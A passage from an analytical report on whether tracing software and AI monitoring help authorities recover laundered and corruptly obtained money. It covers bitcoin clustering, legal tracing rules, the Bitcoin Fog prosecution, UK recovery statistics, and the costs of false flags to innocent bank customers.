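The second inference is weaker. If S is also new, the analyst may choose the wrong address and put the seller's address in the buyer's cluster. This mistake merges the two clusters. If the buyer's has 2,000 addresses and the seller's has 50,000, the analyst assigns all 52,000 to one owner.

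The co-spending rule fails when several people build a payment together, as in a CoinJoin. Each person contributes coins and signs only for those coins, so the sending addresses have different owners. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023), which looked for links among 1,184 cases with activity on the bitcoin blockchain, removed CoinJoins before clustering. It used only the co-spending rule, because other heuristics tend to produce false positives.

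The choice of heuristic also changes the amounts that investigators report. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) measured payments from 15 darknet markets, which sell drugs and other illegal goods, to 117 exchanges, where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money. On the same public ledger, basic clustering gave a total of 823,839 bitcoin, and an improved method of following change gave 937,330, or 13.8 percent more.

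Machine learning may help find cases where heuristics have wrongly merged addresses that belong to different owners. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) represents addresses as lists of numbers and groups them step by step, starting with the most similar. If the heuristics have merged two groups that look very different, an analyst can spot the merge and review it. The merge may still be correct, because one owner may run a business from one group and save in the other.

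A cluster is anonymous until someone connects it to outside information. As *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) explains, the most valuable discovery is usually that coins reached an exchange, because police can ask the exchange for the customer's details. The public trail normally ends at the exchange, because exchanges pool their customers' coins and the coins that leave may have nothing to do with the suspect.

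Seized records offer the best test of these methods, because a service's own database shows which addresses it used. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compares attributions by Chainalysis, the leading seller of tracing software, with records from BestMixer, a service for disguising the origin of coins, and from two darknet markets, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. With such records, researchers can count the addresses that the software wrongly assigned to a service and those it missed. They can do so only for services that police have already caught, and a politician's private wallet leaves far fewer transactions to analyse than a market does.

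It is also unclear how much stolen public money moves this way. Transparency International found only sporadic evidence of officials using cryptocurrency to take bribes or launder the proceeds of corruption, although cases were becoming more common.

### Which money bought the asset?

Even a perfect record of payments may not show whether stolen money bought something. Suppose an account holds £100 of clean money, receives £100 of stolen money and then pays £100 for a painting. The pounds in the account are interchangeable, so only a legal rule can decide whether the clean or the stolen money paid for the painting.

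| Rule | Stolen money in the painting | Stolen money left in the account |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | £0 | £100 |
| Last in, first out | £100 | £0 |
| Proportional | £50 | £50 |
| Full taint | £100 | £100 |

Under the last rule, all money that comes into contact with stolen money counts as stolen. A theft of £100 can therefore leave £200 counted as stolen, so the rule might suit a bank that wants to avoid all contact with crime, but a court cannot use it to decide how much to return.

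English law uses different rules for different disputes. First in, first out comes from *Clayton's Case* (1816), a dispute over a bank account. When a thief has mixed a victim's money with their own, the courts favour the victim. In *Re Hallett's Estate* (1880), the court presumed that the wrongdoer had spent their own money first, leaving the victim's money in the account. In *Re Oatway* (1903), the wrongdoer had bought shares and then wasted the rest of the money, and the court allowed a claim against the shares. A victim in the painting example could therefore claim the painting if the thief had since emptied the account. When the money of several victims is mixed, judges often prefer to share the loss in proportion, as the Court of Appeal did in *Barlow Clowes v Vaughan* (1992).

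American prosecutors have sometimes been able to choose how to trace tainted money through a bank account. In *United States v. Banco Cafetero Panama* (1986), a drug-money case, a federal appeals court let the government treat the tainted money as the first to leave the account, the last to leave, or a proportional share of each withdrawal.

The differences between these rules grow as money moves. If £100 of stolen money passes through ten accounts in turn, and each mixes what it receives with an equal amount of clean money before sending everything on, the final payment is about 0.1 percent stolen under the proportional rule and 100 percent stolen under the full-taint rule. Tracing software that reports a wallet's or account's "exposure" to crime applies a rule of this kind, and its user needs to know which one. The order of payments also matters. If an account falls to £20 before £500 of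 new money arrives, an English court will normally let the victim trace no more than £20 into the balance.

After a conviction, courts in many countries can order the offender to pay the value of what they gained from the crime out of any property, lawfully acquired or not. Prosecutors then do not have to link particular property to the crime. But kleptocrats often cannot be convicted, and a case against the property itself usually requires that link.

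### From a lead to proof

The amount of evidence investigators need depends on what they want to do. They can open a file on an anonymous tip. An American search warrant requires probable cause, a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. To confiscate property without a conviction, the government in Britain or the United States must generally prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

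A program's score does not correspond to any of these standards. The earlier land-register match for a suspect called Smith was more likely right than wrong only if we assume that the suspect owned property there. Some lawyers doubt that a score is enough even for the first steps. Transparency International cites Lefer and Sommerer, who question whether an AI-generated alert can amount to probable cause.

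An unexplained wealth order helps investigators who have a strong lead but cannot prove where the money came from. In Britain, where these orders began in 2018, an agency asks the High Court to make someone explain how they obtained property worth more than £50,000. The usual ground is a reasonable suspicion that the person's known lawful income could not have paid for it. The agency must also show a link to serious crime, except when the person is a politician or official from one of most foreign countries. The order does not transfer the property, but if the owner has no reasonable excuse for failing to respond, a court in a later civil case will presume that the property came from crime unless the owner proves otherwise.

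Software can do the income comparison that supports an application, but it cannot establish suspicion by itself. In *National Crime Agency v Baker* (2020), the High Court discharged three orders over London homes connected with the daughter and grandson of Kazakhstan's former president. The agency had pointed to the offshore companies and foundations that held the homes, but the judge held that complex offshore structures alone are not a reason to believe that someone is using them for a wrongful purpose. A high DATACROS complexity score would presumably face the same objection.

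When the software's inference is itself the evidence, the defence cannot cross-examine it like a witness. The defence instead needs to know which heuristic made each important link and what data it used, and must be able to repeat the analysis. Sellers of tracing software treat some of that information as a trade secret.

### *United States v. Sterlingov*

These issues arose together in the prosecution of Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish national whom US authorities arrested in 2021 and accused of running Bitcoin Fog. Bitcoin Fog was a mixer, a service that pools users' coins and pays out different ones to hide where they came from. L33tz and Baydakova report that, according to the government, Bitcoin Fog had processed close to $336 million in bitcoin, including $78 million related to darknet markets.

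The government's experts used Chainalysis's program, Reactor, to identify more than 900,000 Bitcoin Fog addresses and trace payments between them, Sterlingov and the markets. Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) describes Reactor's three methods: co-spending, patterns of behaviour specific to one service, and outside information such as leaks, court documents and exchange records. The combination of methods varied by cluster. According to the website FinIntegrity, co-spending was the only method used for one darknet market, Sheep Market, whereas Abraxas Market needed more than one.

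The defence called Reactor "junk science" that had no known error rate and had not undergone peer review. American judges decide whether to admit expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*. They weigh whether the method has been tested, whether it has passed peer review, how often it errs and whether specialists accept it. A method can fail on one of these factors and still be admissible.

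Judge Randolph Moss conceded much of the factual criticism. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) accepts that some of the heuristics had not been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis did not collect an error rate in one place. He admitted the evidence because he found substantial support for its reliability elsewhere:

- An FBI analyst testified that exchanges' replies to subpoenas regularly confirmed Reactor's attributions.
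- A Chainalysis witness said that the program was cautious and tended to leave addresses out.
- A cooperating defendant in a confidential matter had reviewed a set of clustered addresses, with a reported accuracy of 99.9146 percent.
- Agents had sent undercover payments through Bitcoin Fog, and Reactor attributed the addresses correctly.
- Tracing by hand and a competitor's software gave similar results.
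- Sterlingov's own pretrial testimony agreed with Reactor about links between Bitcoin Fog and his accounts.

The undercover payments are the most convincing of these, because they tested the service at issue and the agents knew the right answer. The subpoenas are less relevant than they seem, because a lawful exchange can confirm that an address belongs to it, but a criminal mixer does not answer subpoenas. The 99.9146 percent figure comes from one person's review. Applied to 900,000 addresses, it would imply about 770 errors, but there is no evidence that it holds for other clusters, and it does not measure how many addresses the software missed.

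Moss also gave weight to how widely governments and banks use Chainalysis. Some of this reasoning is circular, as Fortune (2024) noted, since agencies may buy a product because courts accept it. The academic support Moss cited is a better argument, though it mainly concerns co-spending.

The defence did get a more detailed account of the behavioural heuristics. According to the court's explanation, reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the government obtained the account from Chainalysis at the court's urging and passed it to defence lawyers. The account did not exist when the government's experts wrote their reports, and the court restricted Sterlingov's personal access to it. The defence also proposed that its own expert, Bryan Bishop, examine Reactor's source code, and Chainalysis (2023) responded with a draft order to keep the code secret. Moss concluded that the defence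 had received extensive information and had been able to check the results.

His ruling settled only that a jury could hear the evidence. To admit it, he had to find it more likely than not that the method was reliable and that the experts had applied it properly. To convict, the jury had to find guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and it had other evidence to consider, including forum posts, internet address records and material found in Sterlingov's possession. It convicted Sterlingov on 12 March 2024, and he was sentenced to twelve and a half years.

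Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test* explains that earlier American rulings on blockchain analysis had mostly concerned search warrants, which can rest on evidence that would not pass *Daubert*. Rule 702 applies in both civil and criminal trials, so prosecutors who sue to confiscate a kleptocrat's bitcoin can expect the same dispute over expert evidence.

Sterlingov appealed, and the hearing in May 2026 centred on whether Washington was the right place to try him. The appeals court later upheld the conviction. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to Bitcoin Fog reliable enough.

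## Have these tools increased the money recovered?

Sterlingov's conviction shows that tracing software can help prosecutors win a case, but no published study appears to have established whether such tools increase the total amount recovered. The available evidence concerns four different results: better alerts, more useful intelligence, more assets frozen, and more money confiscated and returned. An improvement in one does not guarantee an improvement in the next, because a launderer may, for example, empty an account before a correct alert leads to a freeze.

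### Better alerts

The best-known results come from HSBC, which built a monitoring system called Dynamic Risk Assessment with Google and began piloting it in 2021. The system scores customers using their payments, background records and earlier suspicions about them. HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* reports that the bank now finds two to four times as much financial crime, with 60 percent fewer false positive cases. Google Cloud's *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC* instead reports 60 percent fewer alerts.

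A 60 percent fall in total alerts is different from a 60 percent fall in false alerts. Suppose the old system raised 1,000 alerts, 50 of them correct, and the new one raises 200 correct alerts. If total alerts fell by 60 percent, there would be 400, and half would be correct. If only false alerts fell by 60 percent, there would be 380 false alerts and 200 correct ones, so about a third would be correct. Either would be a large improvement, but a bank deciding whether to buy the system would want to know which it was.

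"Financial crime" here also seems to mean suspected crime. In *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue, 2025), Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, said the bank was finding more than twice as many suspicious activity reports (SARs) as under its old rules. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator, describes an unnamed global bank whose system has the same name and similar results. That bank filed more than 137,000 reports worldwide in 2025. None of these accounts shows how many reports led to investigations or how much money authorities froze as a result. HSBC now plans to add LLM agents and expects to intervene twice as fast when it detects a risk.

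Two other Hong Kong banks came closer to disrupting criminals. One, a digital bank, compared the photographs that customers submit when they open an account or log in. It found more than 200 accounts whose pictures shared suspicious details, such as the same furniture or a similar moving vehicle, and its findings later helped police investigate the groups behind such accounts. The bank's transaction alerts fell by 25 percent, largely because it was rejecting suspects when they applied for accounts. But a rejected money mule can apply to another bank, so one bank's success may not reduce laundering across the city.

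Another large bank uses its models to freeze payments in near real time, but HKMA gives no total for the money stopped. It reports that machine learning rated 42 percent of customers as high risk where the old rules had rated them medium. The higher ratings are evidence of better detection only if those customers turn out to be criminals.

### From intelligence to frozen assets

Britain's National Economic Crime Centre (NECC), part of the National Crime Agency (NCA), runs a project called Data Fusion that combines data from eight large banks with law enforcement data. Five of the banks also lend it staff. According to the NCA's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*, the project has sent more than 100 pieces of financial intelligence to the NCA and its partners since July 2025. As a result, the NCA opened more than 50 lines of intelligence work, and banks received more than 50 warnings they could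 use to adjust their controls.

This is evidence of useful intelligence, but the report gives no sum of money for it. It also lists machine learning and large language models as future improvements, so the results so far probably come more from pooled data and shared staff. The centre does give a sum for an older partnership, the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, in which banks and investigators exchange information about cases. The taskforce contributed to a total of £47.2 million in 2025/26, which includes money its members only identified as well as money that authorities restrained or seized.

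The best published attempt to link suspicious activity reports (SARs) to money covers SARs in general. British investigators record seizures in a shared database, where they can tick a box if a SAR helped. According to the Home Office's progress report *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025), these records show that in 2022/23 SARs assisted in freezing or seizing £230.4 million, or 36 percent of the total, and in confiscation and forfeiture orders worth £51.6 million, or 18 percent of the total.

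Many court orders concern assets that police froze in earlier years, and investigators may have forgotten the original SAR by the time a court rules. Some never know about it, because the intelligence reaches them with its source removed. The lower share for court orders therefore does not mean that half the cases based on SARs collapsed, and the analysts treat their figures as minimums. But a tick can mean that the SAR supplied anything from the tip that opened the case to a minor detail, and it does not show whether software or a bank clerk first noticed the customer.

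A rule change in January 2023 suggests that more reports do not always lead to more frozen money. British firms that suspect a payment can ask the NCA for consent before making it, and a refusal gives police time to freeze the funds. The government raised the threshold for these requests from £250 to £1,000 and added an exemption. Firms then made fewer requests, but this had no marked effect on the amount frozen. The requests they stopped making were mostly about small sums, so the extra reports from a bank like HSBC could still be valuable, though their number alone does not show whether they are.

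### What share of criminal money do authorities recover?

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized or froze less than 1 percent of laundered money, and probably about 0.2 percent. It compared known seizures with an estimated $1.6 trillion laundered in 2009. Europol's *Does crime still pay?* (2016) found that authorities in the European Union froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and confiscated 1.1 percent. Europol divided the roughly €1.2 billion that member states confiscated each year by the estimated €110 billion that illegal markets earned.

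The share of criminal proceeds recovered can also be estimated for Britain. Taylor cites a recent government estimate that crime in England and Wales generated at least £21.9 billion in 2023/24. Authorities there and in Northern Ireland recovered £243.3 million that year, or about 1.1 percent of that amount. The NCA considers it a realistic possibility that criminals launder more than £100 billion a year in or through the UK, which would lower the share to about 0.2 percent. *£325bn of 'dirty money' moves through UK annually, study finds* (O'Donoghue, 2026) reports an estimate that would lower it to 0.07 percent.

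Much of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. The £21.9 billion is income from crime in England and Wales, while the larger figures include foreign money passing through British banks and companies, and the £325 billion also covers tax evasion. By all three estimates, criminals appear to keep nearly everything. But the largest estimate is about fifteen times the smallest, so we cannot use the share of money recovered to tell whether a new tool has raised recoveries by a fifth or even doubled them.

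### Why British recoveries rose in 2025/26

Authorities in England, Wales and Northern Ireland recovered £345.3 million in the year to March 2026, up 20 percent, according to the Home Office's *Summary of latest statistics* (2026). The table breaks this down using the Home Office's *Proceeds of crime recovered* (2026).

| Legal route | 2024/25 (£m) | 2025/26 (£m) | Change (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
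| Confiscation after a conviction | 158.0 | 150.9 | −7.1 |
| Forfeited bank accounts | 65.0 | 100.4 | +35.4 |
| Forfeited cash and valuables | 57.1 | 55.4 | −1.7 |
| Civil recovery in the High Court | 7.5 | 38.5 | +31.0 |
| Total (some rows do not add up exactly) | 287.8 | 345.3 | +57.5 |

More than half of the increase in bank account forfeitures came from cases worth at least £1 million. There appear to have been only eight, which together brought in £33.3 million. The number of smaller cases also rose by a third, from 1,118 to 1,489. Better monitoring at banks could plausibly have contributed to that rise, since a bank's suspicion often comes before a freeze, but more police effort would have had the same effect.

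The 20 percent increase also follows a fairly weak year. Recoveries had already reached about £343 million in 2022/23, when a single High Court order contributed £53.9 million. After inflation, recoveries in 2025/26 were lower than in 2022/23.

Frozen assets rose by 30 percent to £1.1 billion, and a few cases again accounted for much of the value. Restraint orders, which stop suspects from disposing of assets before a possible confiscation, made up £677.0 million. Of that, £484.0 million came from 84 orders, according to the Home Office's *Proceeds of crime denied* (2026). These totals are approximate because officials count each restraint order at the midpoint of its value band, according to the Home Office's *User guide to Asset recovery statistics* (2026). An order in the £1 million to £5 million band, for example, counts as £3 million.

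Authorities also reported freezing £590.3 million in cases of grand corruption, meaning the abuse of high office by senior officials. This money cannot all be part of the £1.1 billion, although Taylor describes it as more than half of that total. Authorities froze £526.1 million of it under civil powers, but the £1.1 billion includes only £376.4 million frozen or seized under those powers. The corruption money not counted in the £1.1 billion probably comes from High Court freezing orders, which the Home Office reports separately and which covered £614.4 million that year.

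The "corruption" label is provisional, because agencies apply it when their intelligence suggests a foreign official's money is involved. The Home Office's *Annexes* (2026) gives a narrower count of £33.2 million restrained and £388,000 recovered in cases with bribery or corruption as the main offence.

The value of property covered by unexplained wealth orders grew the most, from £1.8 million to £451.5 million in a year. That property is under investigation, and its owners may keep some or all of it. Taylor attributes the growth to cost protection. The NCA had to pay its opponents' legal costs when it lost the *Baker* case in 2020, but since 2022 an agency that loses such a case has generally not had to pay them unless it behaved improperly. This protection probably made agencies more willing to apply, but it can't explain the timing by itself, because it had already been in force for years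 when the total was £1.8 million. A few very large cases more likely caused the sudden jump.

### How much credit can software take?

Nobody can calculate how much software contributed to these results, because the Home Office does not publish how investigators first found each asset. Software is most likely to have contributed to the growth in smaller bank account forfeitures, worth about £16 million. Cash seizures result more from police searches, and many of the year's receipts came from cases that began before the newest tools existed.

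In a settlement announced in November 2026, two Chinese nationals agreed to give up £55 million of British assets linked to a Singapore money-laundering scandal. *Quick wins, lost scrutiny* (Taylor, 2026) traces the case to a Singapore police operation in 2023 and to reporting on the suspects' London spending by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. The National Crime Agency (NCA) then used unexplained wealth orders and freezing orders to get the suspects to negotiate. Investigators may have used tracing software, but because the case settled early, how they found the property will not be tested at trial.

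### Where the money gets stuck

The Home Office's *International asset recovery* (2026) shows that little frozen corruption money has completed the recovery process. The table combines the publication's criminal and civil totals.

| Year | Grand corruption money frozen (£m) | Recovered (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| 2021/22 | 333.6 | 61.8 |
| 2022/23 | 283.3 | 129.9 |
| 2023/24 | 13.8 | 55.5 |
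| 2024/25 | 35.9 | 2.1 |
| 2025/26 | 590.3 | 3.4 |

Over six years, authorities froze about £1,357 million and recovered £253 million, or 19 percent. The share rises to 33 percent if the latest freezes are left out, since courts have had little time to rule on them. Both percentages are rough because some of the recovered money was frozen before 2020 or never frozen. Britain returned nothing to foreign governments under the UN corruption convention in 2025/26. The Home Office says this is because no case was completed that year.

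The need for foreign cooperation is one obstacle to recovering money. Outside grand corruption, completed cases in which Britain recovered assets for another country and shared them totalled only £356,000 in 2025/26. A case can stall if the suspect's family runs the country that was robbed, as in Equatorial Guinea, even if software finds the assets quickly. Returning recovered money to such a government is also difficult, since a direct payment could give it back to the people who stole it.

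Litigation can also limit how much money agencies recover. A rich owner can contest every link in a trace for years, and the agency has to pay for its side throughout. British guidance therefore allows agencies to settle for less than they claimed if the sum is reasonable given the cost of litigation and the chance of losing. Better evidence should improve the agency's bargaining position. But Taylor argues that settling harms the public because the professionals who helped buy the property may escape scrutiny.

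Authorities may win in court and still not recover the money. Offenders in England and Wales owed £2.8 billion on confiscation orders, of which officials considered only £207 million recoverable, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Targeting the Untouchables* (2025). Almost half of the debt was interest on old orders concerning hidden assets, which courts believed the offenders had but nobody could find. Some of those assets may no longer exist, but where they do, better tracing might help more than anywhere else in the system.

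Staff time limits every stage. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 promising leads a year and can investigate 100. Doubling the number of leads recovers no more money if the agency still picks its 100 cases the same way. A tool that ranks the leads better could raise the average value of those cases without adding staff. Software cannot help if a government closes the team that would have used the leads, as the United States did in 2025.

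### Do the gains last?

Launderers can respond to a new detection system by changing their behaviour or moving to a bank with a weaker one. HSBC was quoting its two-to-four-times figure about a year after Google began selling the product in 2023, and the HKMA repeated it in June 2026. A figure that stays the same for years cannot show whether the advantage has grown or shrunk. A fall in alerts would also be ambiguous, because criminals could have been deterred or could have learned to avoid notice.

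Criminals also have AI tools. In a 2025 horizon scan on AI and deepfakes, FATF warned that synthetic faces, voices and documents can undermine banks' remote identity checks. The National Crime Agency reports that launderers are using automation and synthetic identities. Many of the methods described so far depend on records referring to real people, so a convincing fake customer makes all of them less effective.

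A more speculative concern is that criminals could use AI to run shell companies. LLM agents can already handle much of a small firm's correspondence and bookkeeping, so they might make a shell company look like a working business at little cost. The owner might also need fewer human intermediaries, whose files can leak and who can testify in court. But an agent's logs could be excellent evidence if investigators obtained them, and British companies must have at least one human director, though that person may be a nominee. There is little public evidence yet on how often criminals run companies this way.

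The University of the West of England is leading a 15-month study of how asset recovery affects criminals' behaviour. The National Economic Crime Centre and the Home Office are funding the study, which may help explain how launderers adapt but will not measure how much software adds to the money recovered.

### A study that could isolate the effect

Old confiscation orders for hidden assets would suit a randomised trial. A court has already ordered payment, so authorities can recover money from a newly found asset without prosecuting the original crime again. Researchers would sort the orders by size, age and the countries involved, then randomly divide the orders in each category between two teams of investigators, so that both teams had similar cases. The teams would have the same training and hours, but one would use the new tools and the other would use existing methods.

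The main result should be the share of orders that produce any new payment, because a single £50 million discovery could decide a comparison of total money recovered. If the tools raise this share from 10 to 15 percent, the trial would need about 700 orders in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also record the money collected after costs and every freeze that a court later lifts. Following the cases for several years would show whether early discoveries turn into payments, and repeating the trial later with new orders would test whether any advantage lasts.

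Most of these offenders would be drug dealers and fraudsters, and there are too few kleptocracy cases to randomise. Agencies could instead keep a dated log of each kleptocracy case, recording who or what produced the first lead, whether another method had already found the asset, and what happened to the asset in court. Even a few years of these records would give a better estimate of software's contribution than annual recovery totals do.

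## Who is wrongly flagged, and what happens to them?

Recovery figures show how much money authorities take from suspects, but not how many honest customers banks wrongly flag. That number depends mainly on how rare criminals are.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million bank accounts belong to criminals. A model with 80 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag 800 criminal accounts and 99,990 innocent ones, so its precision, the share of its flags that are right, would be about 0.8 percent. Even if it flagged all 1,000 criminal accounts, its precision would be only about 1 percent. For half of its flags to be right at 80 percent recall, it could flag only 800 innocent accounts, a false-positive rate of about 0.008 percent, or one in 12,500.

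Banks also score customers repeatedly. If the model ran every month and its errors were independent, it would flag about 11 percent of innocent customers at least once a year. In practice, it would flag fewer people but many of them repeatedly, because traits that trigger false flags, such as a common name or regular transfers abroad, persist from month to month.

Banks don't normally act on a model's flag alone. Suppose an analyst reviews the flagged accounts first, clearing 95 percent of the innocent ones and passing on 90 percent of the criminal ones. An investigator then clears 90 percent of the remaining innocent accounts and keeps 90 percent of the remaining criminal ones. After both reviews, 0.5 percent of the innocent accounts and 81 percent of the criminal ones are still flagged.

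| Stage | Criminal accounts | Innocent accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 800 | 99,990 | 0.8% |
| Passed on by the analyst | 720 | about 5,000 | 13% |
| Kept by the investigator | 648 | about 500 | 56% |

This is a large improvement, but at ten minutes per flag the first stage alone would take about 16,800 hours. The improvement also depends on reviewers judging each case independently. If the analyst accepted the model's flag without question in half of the cases, about 5,250 innocent accounts would remain flagged instead of 500.

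Analysts have reasons to defer to a flag. A bank that misses laundering can face prosecution, as NatWest did in 2021, while a customer who loses an account by mistake can usually do little more than complain. Escalating a doubtful case is therefore safer for the analyst than clearing it. Zhang and colleagues, who tested AI-written case summaries at the Singapore bank OCBC, warn that the summaries may also sway analysts, even when meant only as an aid. They instructed the language model to cite only features that had contributed to the score, and people periodically check the summaries for discriminatory wording.

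Human review can also be poor when it involves no AI-written text. Professional Security reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, found that firms varied in how well they investigated alerts from a commercial tool for finding money mules.

### From a flag to a closed account

A foreign student in Britain might have a six-week-old account and receive tuition money from several relatives abroad. International guidance treats a new account held by a non-domestic customer as a warning sign. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) points out that international students and temporary residents can fit this description without doing anything wrong.

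If the analyst remains suspicious, the bank must send a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the National Crime Agency. The legal threshold is low, as English courts have defined suspicion as thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist. A bank can therefore be right to report a customer who turns out to be innocent. The bank may hold a payment while it waits for the agency's consent. Police can also ask a magistrates' court to freeze the account, and the student may first learn of the problem when a card stops working.

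The bank's staff usually can't explain why. Telling a customer about a SAR is a crime, known as tipping off, if it is likely to prejudice an investigation. *POCA Advisory Issue 3* (Clare and Clifford, 2026) describes *R v Osmond*, decided by the Court of Appeal this year, as a rare example of a prosecution for tipping off. Even if prosecution is unlikely, silence is safest for the bank. The rule is useful because a launderer who was warned could move the money, but it also prevents an innocent customer from correcting a mistake, for example by showing the bank a tuition bill.

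In *Shah v HSBC* (2012), Jayesh Shah, a businessman with interests in Zimbabwe, and his wife sued HSBC after it delayed several of his transfers while it reported its suspicions. They claimed to have lost more than $300 million because the delays, and the bank's refusal to explain them, led the Zimbabwean authorities to act against the couple. The High Court rejected the claim because the bank's staff had genuinely been suspicious and the bank was entitled to withhold its reasons. The case predates modern machine learning, but a customer flagged by a model would face the same difficulty.

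A bank can also close the account without proving anything. In *The treatment of Politically Exposed Persons* (2024), a review of 15 firms, the FCA found that five had inadequate procedures for telling customers about rejections or closures. One used a template with the words "we won't be able to tell you why your account(s) has been closed." Another gave 60 days' notice, as the rules then required, but no reason beyond its right to close the account under its terms and conditions.

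A closure can also affect the customer's applications to other banks. British firms can report suspected mules to the National Fraud Database, which other firms check when someone applies for an account. To file a report, a firm needs evidence that the mule knew what they were doing. Between January 2022 and September 2023, firms reported only 37 percent of the mules whose accounts they had closed, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. The share ranged from 6 percent at one firm to 66 percent at another.

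The unreported customers were not necessarily innocent. Some firms had policies against reporting attempted fraud, small losses or people in certain age groups, and when the FCA reviewed decisions not to report, it disagreed with nearly a third of them. Still, a bank can close an account on weaker evidence than the database requires, and the range suggests that what happens to a customer next depends heavily on their bank.

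### How many closures are mistakes?

In September 2026 the FCA published a review of money mules covering 35 firms. According to Clare and Clifford, firms closed 230,000 suspected mule accounts in 2025, up from 185,000 in 2023. Eastern Eye's *Nearly 240,000 UK Money Mule Accounts Closed* (2026) gives the 2025 figure as 238,396.

Banks ended 453,230 customer relationships for financial crime reasons in 2024/25, ten times the 45,091 in 2016/17, according to the annual returns that firms send to the FCA (*Information on annual financial crime data return*, 2026). This count includes crimes other than laundering, such as benefit fraud.

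Neither figure shows how many closures were mistakes. Many of the accounts did carry stolen money. The FCA found that fraudsters usually moved the money through two or three mule accounts before cashing out, splitting it into smaller payments that were harder to trace. A bank may also correctly identify an account that carried stolen money but wrongly suspect its owner, for example if a criminal tricked the owner into passing on a payment or took over the account.

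No regulator or bank appears to have published the error rate for closures of suspected mule accounts. If 5 percent of the closures in 2025 were mistakes, about 12,000 accounts were wrongly closed. Complaints are a poor guide to the error rate because a wrongly suspected customer may move to another bank without complaining, and a guilty one may complain in the hope of getting the account back.

### Politicians and their relatives

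Politically exposed persons (PEPs) face extra checks because of their jobs, as do their families and close associates. These checks matter in kleptocracy cases because corrupt officials often put property in relatives' names. But the checks also affect many people with no connection to corruption.

Seven of the 15 firms in the FCA's 2024 review defined PEPs or their connections more widely than the regulator expected. One routinely included in-laws, grandparents and cousins as "distant family members", and another treated union representatives and party candidates as close associates if they had a professional link to a PEP. Five firms also lacked suitable procedures for reviewing someone's status after the official left office. Better name matching would make some of these errors worse, because it would flag more of the people whom these definitions wrongly include.

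The review found fewer rejections and account closures than politicians' complaints might suggest. In the year to June 2023, the 15 firms had 8,234 British PEPs and 10,989 relatives and associates as customers. They turned away or dropped about 0.7 percent of the PEPs and 0.6 percent of the relatives and associates for reasons related to financial crime. One firm made about two-thirds of these decisions. All 15 firms denied rejecting people merely for being PEPs, and the FCA found no such case in the 40 customer files it examined.

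Forty files from five firms are too few to rule out unfair closures, and only one of those files involved a closed account. The review also gives no comparable rate for ordinary customers, so it can't show whether PEPs were more likely to lose their accounts. It has more direct evidence of smaller burdens. One firm already had enough information about a long-standing customer's wealth and salary, but still contacted the customer several times and then approached their employer.

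In 2025 the FCA revised its guidance to make clear that non-executive board members of British civil service departments are not PEPs. PEPs, their relatives and their close associates can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. All of this concerns Britain's own officials, whom British law treats as lower risk than foreign ones unless there are other warning signs. The daughter of an honest minister in a country known for corruption can expect closer scrutiny.

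### Who bears more of the error?

Migrants probably get more false alerts for the same reasons as the foreign student, and many also send money home regularly. People with common names are more likely to match someone else's entry on a sanctions list, and the match can recur at every bank they try. In the United States, this affects Hispanic customers more than white ones.

Charities in conflict zones have to pay staff and suppliers in the places banks consider most dangerous. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an American association, two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad reported banking problems. Delayed transfers were the most common, affecting 37 percent, while about 6 percent had lost an account. The survey does not show how many of these problems came from automated alerts or how many of the banks' concerns were justified.

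In the 2026 mule review, suspected mule accounts were more concentrated among younger customers at challenger banks, the newer competitors to the big high-street banks, and men held two-thirds of them. Recruiters may target young men, or banks may watch them more closely. To tell whether some groups are wrongly flagged more than others, researchers would need to know how often banks suspect innocent customers in each group. Banks do not appear to publish these rates.

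Removing sensitive information from a model does not guarantee fair treatment. OCBC's mule model excludes gender and ethnicity but includes age, country of domicile and the places where customers send or receive money. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such features can act as proxies for protected characteristics and say the features need regular review.

### Testing a model for unfairness

Multerer and colleagues, from the Swiss research institute IDSIA and the bank UBS, propose a way to measure the effect of a customer's country on a model's decisions. They separate the part that works through the customer's behaviour from the part that does not:

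total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

Suppose a model flags 1 percent of payments when every sender is in country B. Multerer and colleagues change the country to A but keep the senders' behaviour as it would have been in B, and the rate rises to 1.5 percent. This 0.5-point increase is the direct effect. They then change the behaviour to what is usual in A, and the rate rises to 3 percent. This further 1.5-point increase is the indirect effect. They regard the direct effect as unfair because the model treats people differently even though they behave alike. They consider the indirect effect possibly acceptable.

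The test used the small high-laundering dataset from AMLworld, IBM's collection of simulated payments. The dataset doesn't record customers' countries, so each account was assigned one based on its bank's name or, failing that, the currency the bank used most. Behaviour was a single number based on the number and size of an account's payments. The extra features improved detection, but the models that gained most also tended to be the most unfair.

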